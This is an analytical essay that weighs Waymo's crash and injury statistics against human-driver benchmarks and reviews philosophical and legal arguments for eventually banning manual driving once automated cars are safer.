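The better system makes both people safer. The careful driver gains much less, so the mandate fails a strict test of equal benefit. Vaccination fails it too, since a disease rarely threatens everyone equally. With the worse system, the average driver is still safer, but the careful driver is involved in more crashes. In this example, the careful driver is no worse off only if the system causes at least 30 per cent fewer crashes than the average driver. A system only slightly better than average could therefore reduce total crashes and still not be in everyone's interest, and the Ethics Commission's reasoning about vaccination would then give the careful driver no reason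 to accept the mandate.

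## Have driverless vehicles been shown to be safer than human drivers?

In the cities where Waymo runs driverless taxis, its vehicles have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, including far fewer that injure people. Nobody has yet shown the same for deaths, for other companies' vehicles, or for driverless cars that people might own and use anywhere. A law requiring people to let the car drive would need more evidence than Waymo's crash record, because it could also cover other places and other vehicles.

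Almost all the evidence concerns Waymo. American companies must report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other operators don't, so nobody outside those companies can tell how often their vehicles crash.

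### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver up to June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's taxis drive most. The Waymo and human figures both include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

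| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson formula, a standard method for counts of rare events, to the crash numbers that Waymo's percentages imply. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation assumes the human benchmark is known exactly.

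The last row counts only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and marks it "unknown" until it has the report, so the count could rise. Even if it doubled to six, it would be 90 per cent below the benchmark.

Human drivers don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, according to a national estimate, so Waymo raises the human crash rate used in the first row to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in that row would be about 74 per cent.

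Crashes between vehicles at junctions showed the largest reduction relative to the benchmark. Waymo had 15 that caused an injury, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions that caused an injury, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and a taxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### What researchers outside the company found

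Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (July 2024) judged the safety advantages of self-driving cars to be "aspirational" and unproven. It noted that being unable to get drunk doesn't make a computer a good driver. Waymo's main study at that point covered non-fatal crashes over about seven million miles in a few favourable places. The company has since driven nearly 40 times as far, and its researchers, led by Kusano, published a larger comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a peer-reviewed journal.

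Many sceptics still wanted an analysis by someone other than Waymo. In January, Zipper (2026) collected their objections in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* for Bloomberg. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told him that the companies' numbers looked promising but that he hadn't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence already showed a very large safety advantage.

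Six months after Zipper's article, IIHS published a study that did most of what Liu had asked for. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a gate arm touching the roof, whereas people often don't report real collisions. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they kept, and counted the maybes against the automated vehicles.

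Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89).

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's crashes with cyclists were also slightly more frequent than those of human drivers, but there were only three, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher.

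The two sets of figures use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo includes unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts its taxis serve, whereas Teoh and colleagues count only police-recorded crashes across the whole urban area. This gap would be a good reason for doubt if Waymo's benchmark were the only one available.

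Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below even the lower human figure, even though this comparison counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash and only police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes. Waymo therefore does better against either human figure, though the size of its advantage depends heavily on which one is used.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) doesn't use mileage, so it can include every operator. Jang used a language model to sort crash descriptions into federal categories, then compared the mix of crash types. Relatively few of driverless vehicles' crashes involved a single vehicle or one vehicle turning across another's path. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless vehicles were the vehicle behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were the vehicle in front, whereas human drivers are in each position equally often. These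 findings fit the lower crash rates that the other researchers found, but they can't show that driverless vehicles crash less often.

All of these studies depend on the companies' data. Operators write the crash descriptions, and only Waymo knows exactly how far its taxis have driven. Federal law makes it risky to hide a crash, and an injured person or a police officer would often expose one, so large-scale concealment seems unlikely. Teoh and colleagues recommend a national requirement to report mileage, which would remove much of the remaining doubt.

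### Why deaths are harder to compare

In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). For every 100 million miles driven, 1.19 people died and 74 were injured. A driverless fleet therefore needs to drive far more miles to show a difference in deaths than in injuries.

The rule of three gives the minimum for a fleet with no deaths at all. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). This chance is about 5 per cent when *rn* equals 3. For a fleet that is exactly as deadly as the average, then,

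*n* = 3 ÷ (1.19 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 252 million miles

is the distance it would complete without a death only about one time in twenty. A fleet that does so can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than average. In 2025 the American rate fell to 1.10, Smart Cities Dive reports, which raises the requirement to 273 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall between these two figures. But Zipper counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, though he says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Each death increases the distance a fleet must drive to support the same claim.

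| Deaths so far | Miles needed to match the 2024 rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million |
| 1 | 399 million |
| 2 | 529 million |
| 3 | 652 million |

Even if Waymo's taxis had no more fatal crashes after those two, which each killed one person, the company would have to drive almost twice as far as it had by June 2026.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo has driven fewer miles per death than the average American driver. The arithmetic is correct, but two deaths are too few to support a conclusion. Average drivers would have a mean of 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, and they would have two or more about 45 per cent of the time by chance. Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear answer.

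One of the two crashes shows how odd such small counts can be. In *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, Andrew Miller (2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A human driver hit the line of waiting cars at 98 miles an hour and killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. This crash makes up a third of the statistical case in a 2026 report that called Waymos more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers.

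Simply deleting it would be wrong, because the human figures also include stationary cars that somebody else hit, and a fair count treats both kinds of driver alike. The same applies to a death in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The usual national death rate isn't quite comparable with Waymo's record. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas a fatal five-car pile-up involving one Waymo adds a full fatal crash to Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues counted the human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities and found 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is nearly double the national death rate. Against this benchmark, a fleet with two fatal crashes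 would need only about 286 million miles to show that it was safer than human drivers.

Waymo may therefore be close to a meaningful result, if its taxis have had no more fatal crashes. The company accepts that it can't yet show a statistically significant difference in deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison would require around two billion miles.

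Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since the same sort of crash causes both, but this isn't guaranteed. Liu suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers might wear seat belts less often, which would make a given crash deadlier. A fleet could also avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes deaths.

### Easy roads, empty seats and remote helpers

Liu also objected that Waymo's taxis have mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, while people also drive on fast roads. Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of the human figures, which answers part of the objection. But among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared, 48 per cent of Waymo's happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or below, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. They couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes human mileage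 by speed limit. Waymo's lower injury rate may therefore be partly due to slower streets.

Koopman objects that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. In one comparison, Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless vehicles' crashes, 44 per cent of those with people aboard, and 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Empty vehicles thus explained about 42 per cent of the difference in severity between driverless and human drivers' crashes.

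Empty trips can't explain why Waymo crashes less often. Its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off are 95 per cent rarer than the human benchmark. An empty taxi also puts no driver at risk, which is a benefit if a human would otherwise have driven the same trip.

The benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic. Zipper gives the example of vehicles that are 20 per cent safer but increase total driving by 30 per cent, so crashes rise by 4 per cent. This is a good warning about small safety gains, but if every car matched Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, total driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. People who switched from trains or buses would still face more risk than before.

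The objection about remote assistants is harder to assess. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that no company can show its car is safe without disclosing how much "human babysitting" it gets. Waymo replies that its staff supply information and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found the programme in line with industry practice. An audit of procedures doesn't show how many crashes the assistants prevent. That number hardly matters to a taxi passenger, because the assistants come with the service, but it matters a great deal for a car sold without them.

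### When the whole fleet makes the same mistake

When one person misreads a roadworks sign, other drivers usually read it correctly, but Waymo's vehicles can all make the same mistake because they share software. Daniel Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June after several of the vehicles drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Waymo had issued another recall in December 2025 because its vehicles were passing stopped school buses.

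Because driverless vehicles share software, one repair can reach all of them, whereas no campaign against drink-driving has reached every driver. But an update can also introduce a fault. Koopman told Zipper that the companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because miles driven on old software are weak evidence of how safe the new software is. Waymo defends combining miles from different software versions as normal practice in research on safety technology, and says it tests every major update before release.

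Resetting the count after each major update would be practical for injuries. Over ten million miles, the Waymo benchmark predicts about 38 injury crashes, while Waymo's usual rate would give about seven. A company that drives millions of miles a week could tell these rates apart within weeks or a few months. For deaths, resetting the count could mean that no version ever drove far enough to allow a comparison. Regulators would then have to judge each new version mainly by its injuries, near misses and test results.

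### Which human should the car have to beat?

Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that comparing driverless vehicles with the average human driver sets the standard too low, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a vehicle "safe", but they still think the comparison is legitimate because it reflects how people actually drive.

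The right benchmark depends on the question. A city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis would reduce injuries should compare them with the average driver. A sober, attentive driver who wants to know whether she would be safer as a passenger should compare them with drivers like herself. To justify a law that forced her to stop driving, lawmakers would have to answer both questions.

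Nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so researchers can only estimate the risk of driving sober. The table applies the rule of three to some possible benchmarks for deaths.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All US driving in 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| The same, without deaths from drink-driving | 0.83 | 361 million |
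| Koopman's rough estimate for unimpaired drivers | 0.50 | 600 million |

The middle row excludes the 30 per cent of deaths that involved a driver over the alcohol limit but still counts all the miles driven, so it slightly overstates how safe sober driving is. Koopman's estimate, which Brookings cites, is even stricter.

Waymo's margin over human drivers is larger for injuries. A careful driver would need an injury-crash rate 82 per cent below Waymo's human benchmark to match its taxis. Some drivers may achieve that, but excluding drunk drivers from the average probably wouldn't lower it enough. Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they can't reveal new mistakes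 the system might make elsewhere.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers of newer cars is another demanding test, because Waymo's taxis are modern vehicles and much of the traffic around them is not. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of newer cars with driver assistance. It had 88 and 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims, respectively.

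Newer cars therefore accounted for very little of Waymo's advantage. But those cars dated from 2018 to 2021, and driver assistance has improved since. No study has compared driverless vehicles with an attentive person in a 2026 car that can brake for cyclists, which is the comparison that matters for a future mandate.

### Beyond the mapped cities

There is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has fewer crashes and injuries than human drivers on ordinary streets in its established cities. The evidence comes from police records, insurance claims and mandatory crash reports, and it holds even against a benchmark much less favourable to Waymo than the company's own. The reduction in injuries is also well above the 30 per cent fall in crashes that the careful driver in the earlier invented example needed, although that example concerned crashes the system causes, while Waymo's figures include every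 crash its vehicles are in.

The evidence doesn't extend to driverless vehicles as a class, because a regulator can't infer one company's safety from another's. General Motors' Cruise also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, until one dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023. Joseph Young of IIHS told Zipper that there wasn't enough data to draw any conclusions about Tesla's or Zoox's services.

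Privately owned driverless cars would also operate under different conditions from Waymo's taxis. Waymo maintains its taxis, keeps them to approved areas and can take them all off the road if a fault appears. An owner might drive with a dirty sensor, put off a repair or live where the maps are poor. Millions of people own cars with Level 2 assistance, but a driver has to supervise those cars, so their crash record can't show how safe a car that needs no driver would be.

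Rural roads are a large gap in the evidence. NHTSA's figures imply that about 16,000 people died on them in 2024, roughly two-fifths of all US road deaths. Waymo's published comparison covers urban areas and excludes freeways, so it includes hardly any of the fast country roads where many of these people died.

Waymo also says that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. It has since put vehicles on the streets of Denver. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver rear-ended one there in August 2026 while it was yielding to a pedestrian. A few winters in Denver could show how well the system copes with ice and hidden lane markings. Until then, if a country with long winters required automated driving, it would be relying on a safety record from places where it hardly ever snows.

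## Would it be wrong to drive yourself once automated cars are safer?

Several philosophers argue that once automated cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, it will be wrong to drive yourself on a public road, and that the law should eventually forbid it. So far, researchers have shown this safety advantage only for one company's taxis in some American cities. The argument therefore concerns a future in which automated cars are clearly safer and ordinary people can buy or hire them. Even then, it would be much stronger for some drivers and trips than for others.

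### The drunk robot

Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles as long as they are no safer than human drivers. Once the vehicles are safer for people other than the driver, they argue, it should be illegal for humans to drive.

Sparrow and Howard compare the automated system to a sober driver and the human who takes over from it to a drunk one, because the human makes the car more dangerous. A drunk driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that he usually gets home without hitting anyone, and Sparrow and Howard think a sober human will have no better excuse when the car can drive itself more safely.

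Sparrow and Howard accept that people may risk their own lives but think the right to risk other people's is much weaker. They don't deny that right entirely, because every driver already endangers others, and the law allows speeds that kill people whom a lower limit would save. But the public strongly supports drink-driving laws and increasingly supports laws on passive smoking. They conclude that people resent risks that aren't necessary for the benefits of motor travel. If a machine can provide the same transport with less danger, the extra danger from a human driver is unnecessary.

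### Two lawsuits

Sparrow and Howard expect two kinds of lawsuit to push the law in this direction. In one, a woman driving by hand badly injures a pedestrian, although she could have used her car's up-to-date automated driving system. The pedestrian sues her for negligence in taking the wheel. They think he would probably win if he could show that the system was much less likely to cause a crash, either in general or in that situation. Anyone who drove such a car by hand would then risk a large claim, and political pressure to ban manual driving would grow.

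An injured person, a relative or the government could also sue the manufacturer for selling a car that can't drive itself, or one that lets its owner choose. American courts can apply a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness. Once automated driving is safer, a manufacturer can foresee that some people will get hurt because it offered manual control. Even if a buyer has waived her right to sue, an injured pedestrian has not.

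Neither lawsuit would ban driving, though both would make it more expensive. A German manufacturer could also reply that the Road Traffic Act requires an override in cars that have a driver. The claim against the driver seems more promising, but the pedestrian would have to show that the driver was negligent, and a court might not accept that merely because a machine would have done better. If nearly everyone still drove by hand, a judge could easily find that a careful driver had done all that the law expects. Such lawsuits may therefore succeed only after most people have let their cars take over.

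### What do other people get in return?

Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also conclude that manually driven cars should leave regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer. As part of their argument, they consider why driving is acceptable today. They reject the explanation that the risk from any single trip is too small to count, using a thought experiment about a hand grenade adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan.

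If a man juggled live hand grenades in a busy square because he enjoyed it, most people would want the police to stop him, even if he were so skilled that each performance was no more likely to kill a stranger than a drive across town. Müller and Gogoll conclude from a similar case of their own that the risk in traffic is not negligible and that people do not accept such risks without some form of compensation.

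Their moral argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Driving exposes other people to a risk that is not negligible.
2. Exposing people to such a risk is acceptable only if they get adequate compensation.
3. Today, the compensation is that they benefit from fast and convenient road transport too.
4. Once automated cars provide the same transport with much less risk, the extra risk from manual driving gives other people nothing in return.
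5. Manual driving in regular traffic is then no longer acceptable.

The grenade-juggling example is weak support for the first step. People may object to the juggler because grenades are weapons, because one mistake could kill a crowd, or because they don't believe anyone is that skilled. They might object just as strongly if his performances were a thousand times safer than driving, in which case we could infer little from their reaction about how dangerous driving is.

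The idea of compensation is more persuasive. It explains why people tolerate a delivery van in their street but not a street race, even if the two are equally dangerous. It also distinguishes between the people a manual driver endangers. Two enthusiasts who meet on a mountain road both benefit from a rule that lets them drive, but a child on the pavement or a passenger in an automated car gets nothing from it. However, drivers might be able to compensate people in some other way, such as with money, and then the argument wouldn't lead straight to a ban.

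### Four conditions and a principle

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey complain that Sparrow and Howard compare human drivers to drunk ones without arguing for the comparison. Bhargava and Berkey try to supply the argument, but only for a world where automated cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others.

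Their principle is that if two equally available means would achieve your end about as well and with about the same burden, you must not choose the one that imposes significantly more risk on others. They think a slightly stronger version, which requires the safer choice even when it is modestly more burdensome, best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A person who has been drinking must find another driver or wait until she is sober. Letting an automated car drive would usually be less trouble than either.

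Bhargava and Berkey think an unnecessary danger is no better when it comes from a product in normal use. One could argue that drunk driving is wrong because it misuses a car, whereas a sober driver uses it as its maker intended, but they see no reason why this difference should matter.

The three papers share an argument along these lines:

1. If you drive yourself instead of letting an automated car drive, you add a risk to others that is large enough to matter.
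2. An automated car is available for the trip, does the job as well, and costs you little more.
3. The value of driving yourself does not outweigh the added risk.
4. It is wrong to add such a risk when you have a good alternative and nothing outweighs the risk.
5. So it is wrong to drive yourself on that trip.
6. The law should forbid this wrong.
7. So the law should forbid manual driving on public roads.

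Few people would deny the fourth premise, but the first three and the sixth are open to dispute. The argument also has a gap between its fifth line, which is about one person's trip, and its last, which is about everybody's.

### Is the added risk large enough?

At the American road death rate for 2024, a ten-mile trip carries about a one in 8.4 million chance that somebody, including the driver, will die. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years, the chance is about one in 170. It seems fairer to judge the habit by its total risk, since the question is whether someone may go on driving for years. If only single trips counted, hardly anyone would ever impose a serious risk, yet more than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024.

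Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in the risk of death or serious injury as significant when it falls on a large population. But a percentage increase may not show how much harm a driver adds. Suppose a drunk driver is four times as dangerous to others as a sober one, and an automated car is 82 per cent less dangerous than a sober driver, the same as Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. The table sets the sober driver's risk to others at 1.

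| Choice | Risk to others | Risk with the safer option | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving drunk instead of sober | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Driving sober instead of using the automated car | 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Driving sober instead of using a perfect automated car | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A sober driver is 5.6 times as dangerous as the automated car, and a drunk driver is four times as dangerous as a sober one. Yet the sober driver adds only about a quarter as much risk as the drunk driver does. However safe automated cars become, she can never add more than her own total risk. Driving yourself is therefore the same kind of wrong as driving drunk, but less serious than the comparison suggests. An opponent of manual driving can reply that far more people drive sober than drunk, so the smaller risk each one adds could still cause more deaths in total.

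A defender of driving can also point to the Sunday drive. A woman who goes for a drive just for fun could have stayed at home, where she would endanger nobody on the road, so all the risk of that drive is unnecessary. If she drives herself to work when she could take an automated car, only the difference between her risk and the machine's is unnecessary. The Sunday drive therefore adds more unnecessary risk per mile. Most people see nothing wrong with it, so the defender can ask why she should be condemned for driving herself to work, which adds less.

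Bhargava and Berkey accept the consequence and say that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already. That is consistent, but it weakens their case, because an argument that began from a judgment about drunk driving that almost everyone shares now leads to a conclusion that few people accept. They could still be right, given that most people once thought smoking in a restaurant was harmless enough too.

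The risk premise must also be true of the particular driver. Sparrow and Howard note that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a system can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Someone who considers only total consequences would introduce such a system at once, but a Kantian who thinks we owe duties to each individual might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close that gap quickly, and they think governments should aim to save the most lives in any case.

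This is a good reason not to keep a life-saving system off the market, but it does not show that a driver who is safer than the system wrongs anyone by driving. To persuade her to stop, Sparrow and Howard must also claim that machines will outperform even drivers like her. They support this claim only by citing the general pace of progress in computing.

### Is there an affordable alternative for this trip?

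Bhargava and Berkey think the answer depends on how much more a particular trip would cost a particular person in an automated car. Five dollars may be a modest addition to the cost of a long road trip but not to that of a trip to a nearby supermarket. A fare 25 per cent higher may be modest for a rich person but not for a poor one. Someone who owns an ordinary car may keep driving it for years, because replacing it would be expensive. But if she buys a new ordinary car when she could have had an automated one for the same money, she can't excuse her later driving by saying she has already paid for the car.

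This answers part of the objection about unequal costs, because those who can least afford to change would have the least obligation to do so. It also has the odd result that two neighbours could drive identical cars down the same street, equally well, and only the richer one would be doing wrong. That is ethically defensible, since we often expect more of people who can afford more, but it would be very hard to write into a traffic law.

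The automated car must also be able to make the trip. Bhargava and Berkey consider only Level 5 vehicles, which can go wherever a human can drive. Sparrow and Howard need only Level 4 vehicles that can handle cities and sealled country roads. A speaker quoted by Mind Matters (2020) expected such cars to work first in well-mapped cities and to take a long time to cope with conditions such as gravel roads. A woman who lives at the end of a gravel track may therefore have to drive the last two kilometres herself. She could let the car drive the earlier part of the trip, but only if it had controls for her to use on the track, and she would need to stay in practice.

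People could already reduce the danger to others by taking a bus or a train. Bhargava and Berkey avoid condemning everyone who drives today by pointing out that public transport is often slower, more crowded and less private, and runs to someone else's timetable, so it is often not an equally good means of travel. The argument applies to automated cars and not to buses only because an automated car would keep most of what people like about a car.

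### What is driving worth?

Automated cars would still offer some of what people value about cars, such as leaving when they like and travelling alone. The dispute is about what people get from driving. Sparrow and Howard themselves describe the car as an extension of its driver and a way to exercise agency and express a personality. Mind Matters reports that Matthew Crawford, a philosopher and car mechanic, argues in his book *Why We Drive* that driverless cars would change how people think of themselves even if no government used the cars to control people.

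North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly argues that making choices around other people is part of being human, and that machines which take over too many choices leave people less able to decide for themselves. It cites a British survey in which 91 per cent of respondents said being considerate to other road users matters as much as following the formal rules, and 77 per cent thought good driving sometimes calls for common sense rather than strict obedience to the Highway Code.

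The broad version of this worry is hard to believe, since people who commute by train don't seem to lose their capacity for moral choice. A narrower version is more convincing. Driving is a skill people exercise among strangers, as when a driver slows to let a lorry out of a side road. It is also one of the few skilled and dangerous things that ordinary adults do every day, and some of them are proud of doing it well.

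Bhargava and Berkey treat the lost pleasure of driving as a modest cost. They compare it to the pleasure of drinking, which nobody accepts as a reason to drive drunk, and point out that enthusiasts could still drive on private roads and racetracks. But a racetrack can't replace the courtesy of letting someone out of a side road, or the pleasure many people take in driving themselves somewhere. For a man who spends every free weekend touring on mountain roads, the loss may be much more than modest. Bhargava and Berkey's own rule is to consider costs for each person separately, so it should allow for his case.

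Some people would lose more than a pleasure if human driving were banned, because automated cars would frighten them. In Justia's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, the legal scholar Michael Dorf compares them to people who are afraid of flying. We let those people travel long distances by car, although flying is safer, because forcing them onto a plane would do them real harm. Someone who drives 800 kilometres instead of flying also endangers others on the road, so society already lets one person's fear outweigh some risk to others. Dorf still favours an eventual ban because he thinks the lives saved would outweigh the harm to people who fear automated cars.

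Defenders of driving often appeal to freedom instead. Washington Examiner's *A Right to Keep and Drive Cars?* argues that the law should protect people's right to drive their own cars, go exactly where they want and pull over whenever they like, without relying on computers that track everyone. The journalist Charles Cooke has proposed a constitutional amendment to protect driving, an idea the R Street Institute disputes. Yet an automated car could go anywhere its owner asked and stop at her request, and whether anyone tracks her depends mostly on data rules in either kind of car. She necessarily loses only the freedom to control the vehicle, which the German commission member Christoph Lütge also defended in the interview with TUM.

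*Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* (2020) tries to derive a right to drive from less disputed rights, such as freedom of movement, and finds that it can't. A passenger, after all, moves as freely as a driver. The paper does find that the consequences of allowing or forbidding driving can justify such a right. But it concludes that the harm to others limits the right to private roads, so most drivers would gain little from it.

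These considerations may well outweigh a small risk to strangers, but none obviously outweighs a large one, so the third premise can't be settled before the first. A driver could ask herself whether she would let her neighbours expose her own child to the same added risk for the same reason. Many enthusiasts would honestly say yes, but they need to convince their neighbours, who might say no.

### Speed limits and other risks that people accept

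Societies could save many lives by lowering speed limits or by fitting cars with limiters that drivers can't override, but they mostly choose not to. If it is acceptable to allow those deaths for convenience, it may also be acceptable to allow some so that people can drive themselves.

In reply to an anonymous reviewer who raised speed limiters, Sparrow and Howard predict that the public will see them differently from automated driving. They expect people to have less sympathy for someone who refuses automated driving, because it frees the driver from a chore, while a limiter takes something away from her. The prediction is plausible, but it does not identify a moral difference. Someone who loves driving also loses something when a machine takes over, and a pedestrian's death is just as bad whether the driver was speeding for convenience or had refused automated driving.

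Bhargava and Berkey have a better answer for speed limits. A slower trip takes longer, so it is not an equally good means to the same end. They similarly excuse large SUVs because these vehicles can carry more and protect the people inside. But they would condemn someone who picks a Hummer over a smaller car for a trip among pedestrians when either would do. On their account, time, luggage space and the driver's own safety can justify extra danger to others, but enjoyment can't. It isn't obvious why the five minutes a commuter saves should count for more than a retired man's enjoyment of a two-hour drive. Pointing out that he could enjoy himself in other ways doesn't settle this, because the commuter could also get up five minutes earlier.

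Dorf raises a related objection to his own view. The law generally requires a product to be safe enough, not the safest on the market, so nobody has to drive a Volvo. He replies that what counts as "safe enough" changes as technology improves. Few cars had indicator lights before the 1940s, and hand signals still work, but nobody would now defend selling a car without indicators. This example shows that standards can rise, but it is weak support for removing driving itself, because adding indicators took away nothing that drivers value.

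Another way to deal with an avoidable risk is to permit it and hold the driver responsible for the result, as German law does on motorways. Many stretches have no general speed limit, but Müller and Gogoll point out that a driver can still be liable for a crash in which excessive speed was a major factor, even if the speed alone was not punishable. Someone who accepts this approach at 200 km/h needs a special reason to say that a careful driver at 50 km/h must not drive at all.

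These inconsistencies suggest that a government would have its priorities in the wrong order if it banned manual driving but didn't use much less restrictive measures, such as speed limiters. They don't prove that manual driving would be fine, since perhaps societies should lower their speed limits as well.

### From a wrong to an offence

The law rightly ignores many wrongs, such as breaking promises to friends. Wrongs that endanger strangers are different, and John Stuart Mill's harm principle, a traditional defence of liberty, allows the state to use force to prevent harm to others. Dorf thinks this makes the case against driving stronger than the case for compulsory helmets and seat belts, which mainly protect their users.

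A liberal opponent can answer that, on a common reading of Mill, "harm" means a violation of somebody's rights. A jogger slightly increases the chance that a frail neighbour will fall, and could have used a treadmill, but she violates nobody's rights. If a careful driver also adds too little risk to violate anyone's rights, the state may not forbid her from driving, even if a ban would save lives overall. The opponent then has to explain why drunk driving adds enough risk to violate rights and sober driving does not. The earlier table gives some support, since the drunk driver adds more than three times as much risk, but it doesn't show how much risk violates someone's rights.

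The North Dakota University System article puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that people have a duty to use a product. Showing that buying an automated car is a good choice does not show that every other choice is wrong. The article sets several conditions for such a duty. The technology must significantly reduce risks that others have not accepted, and severe harm must be at stake. There must be no considerably better alternative, either in efficiency or in how fairly it distributes the risks, and the technology must not burden the user excessively.

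The condition about alternatives is harder to meet than it looks, because an automated car should be compared with a human-driven car that brakes for pedestrians, warns the driver when she looks away and perhaps refuses to start if she is drunk. If such a car prevented most of the deaths that an automated one would, a duty to give up driving would be much harder to defend. According to the article, the case for a duty is most convincing for drivers whose medical or other problems make them far more dangerous than average.

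Statistics about lives saved may not meet the burden either. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who points out that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death in the trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Suppose a ban on driving prevented ten deaths in a region and automated cars caused two others. Eight more people would be alive, but the two victims might well have lived without the ban. Every road-safety measure shifts risk from some people to others to some degree, so this objection can't rule out a ban, but it is a reason to require strong evidence before the state compels anyone and to compensate the victims generously.

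Bhargava and Berkey think the state could meet the burden, but they defend a narrower ban than the one in the numbered argument. They would ban companies from making and selling new manually driven cars for public roads, but they think an immediate ban on manual driving would be unacceptable because many people couldn't afford to replace their cars.

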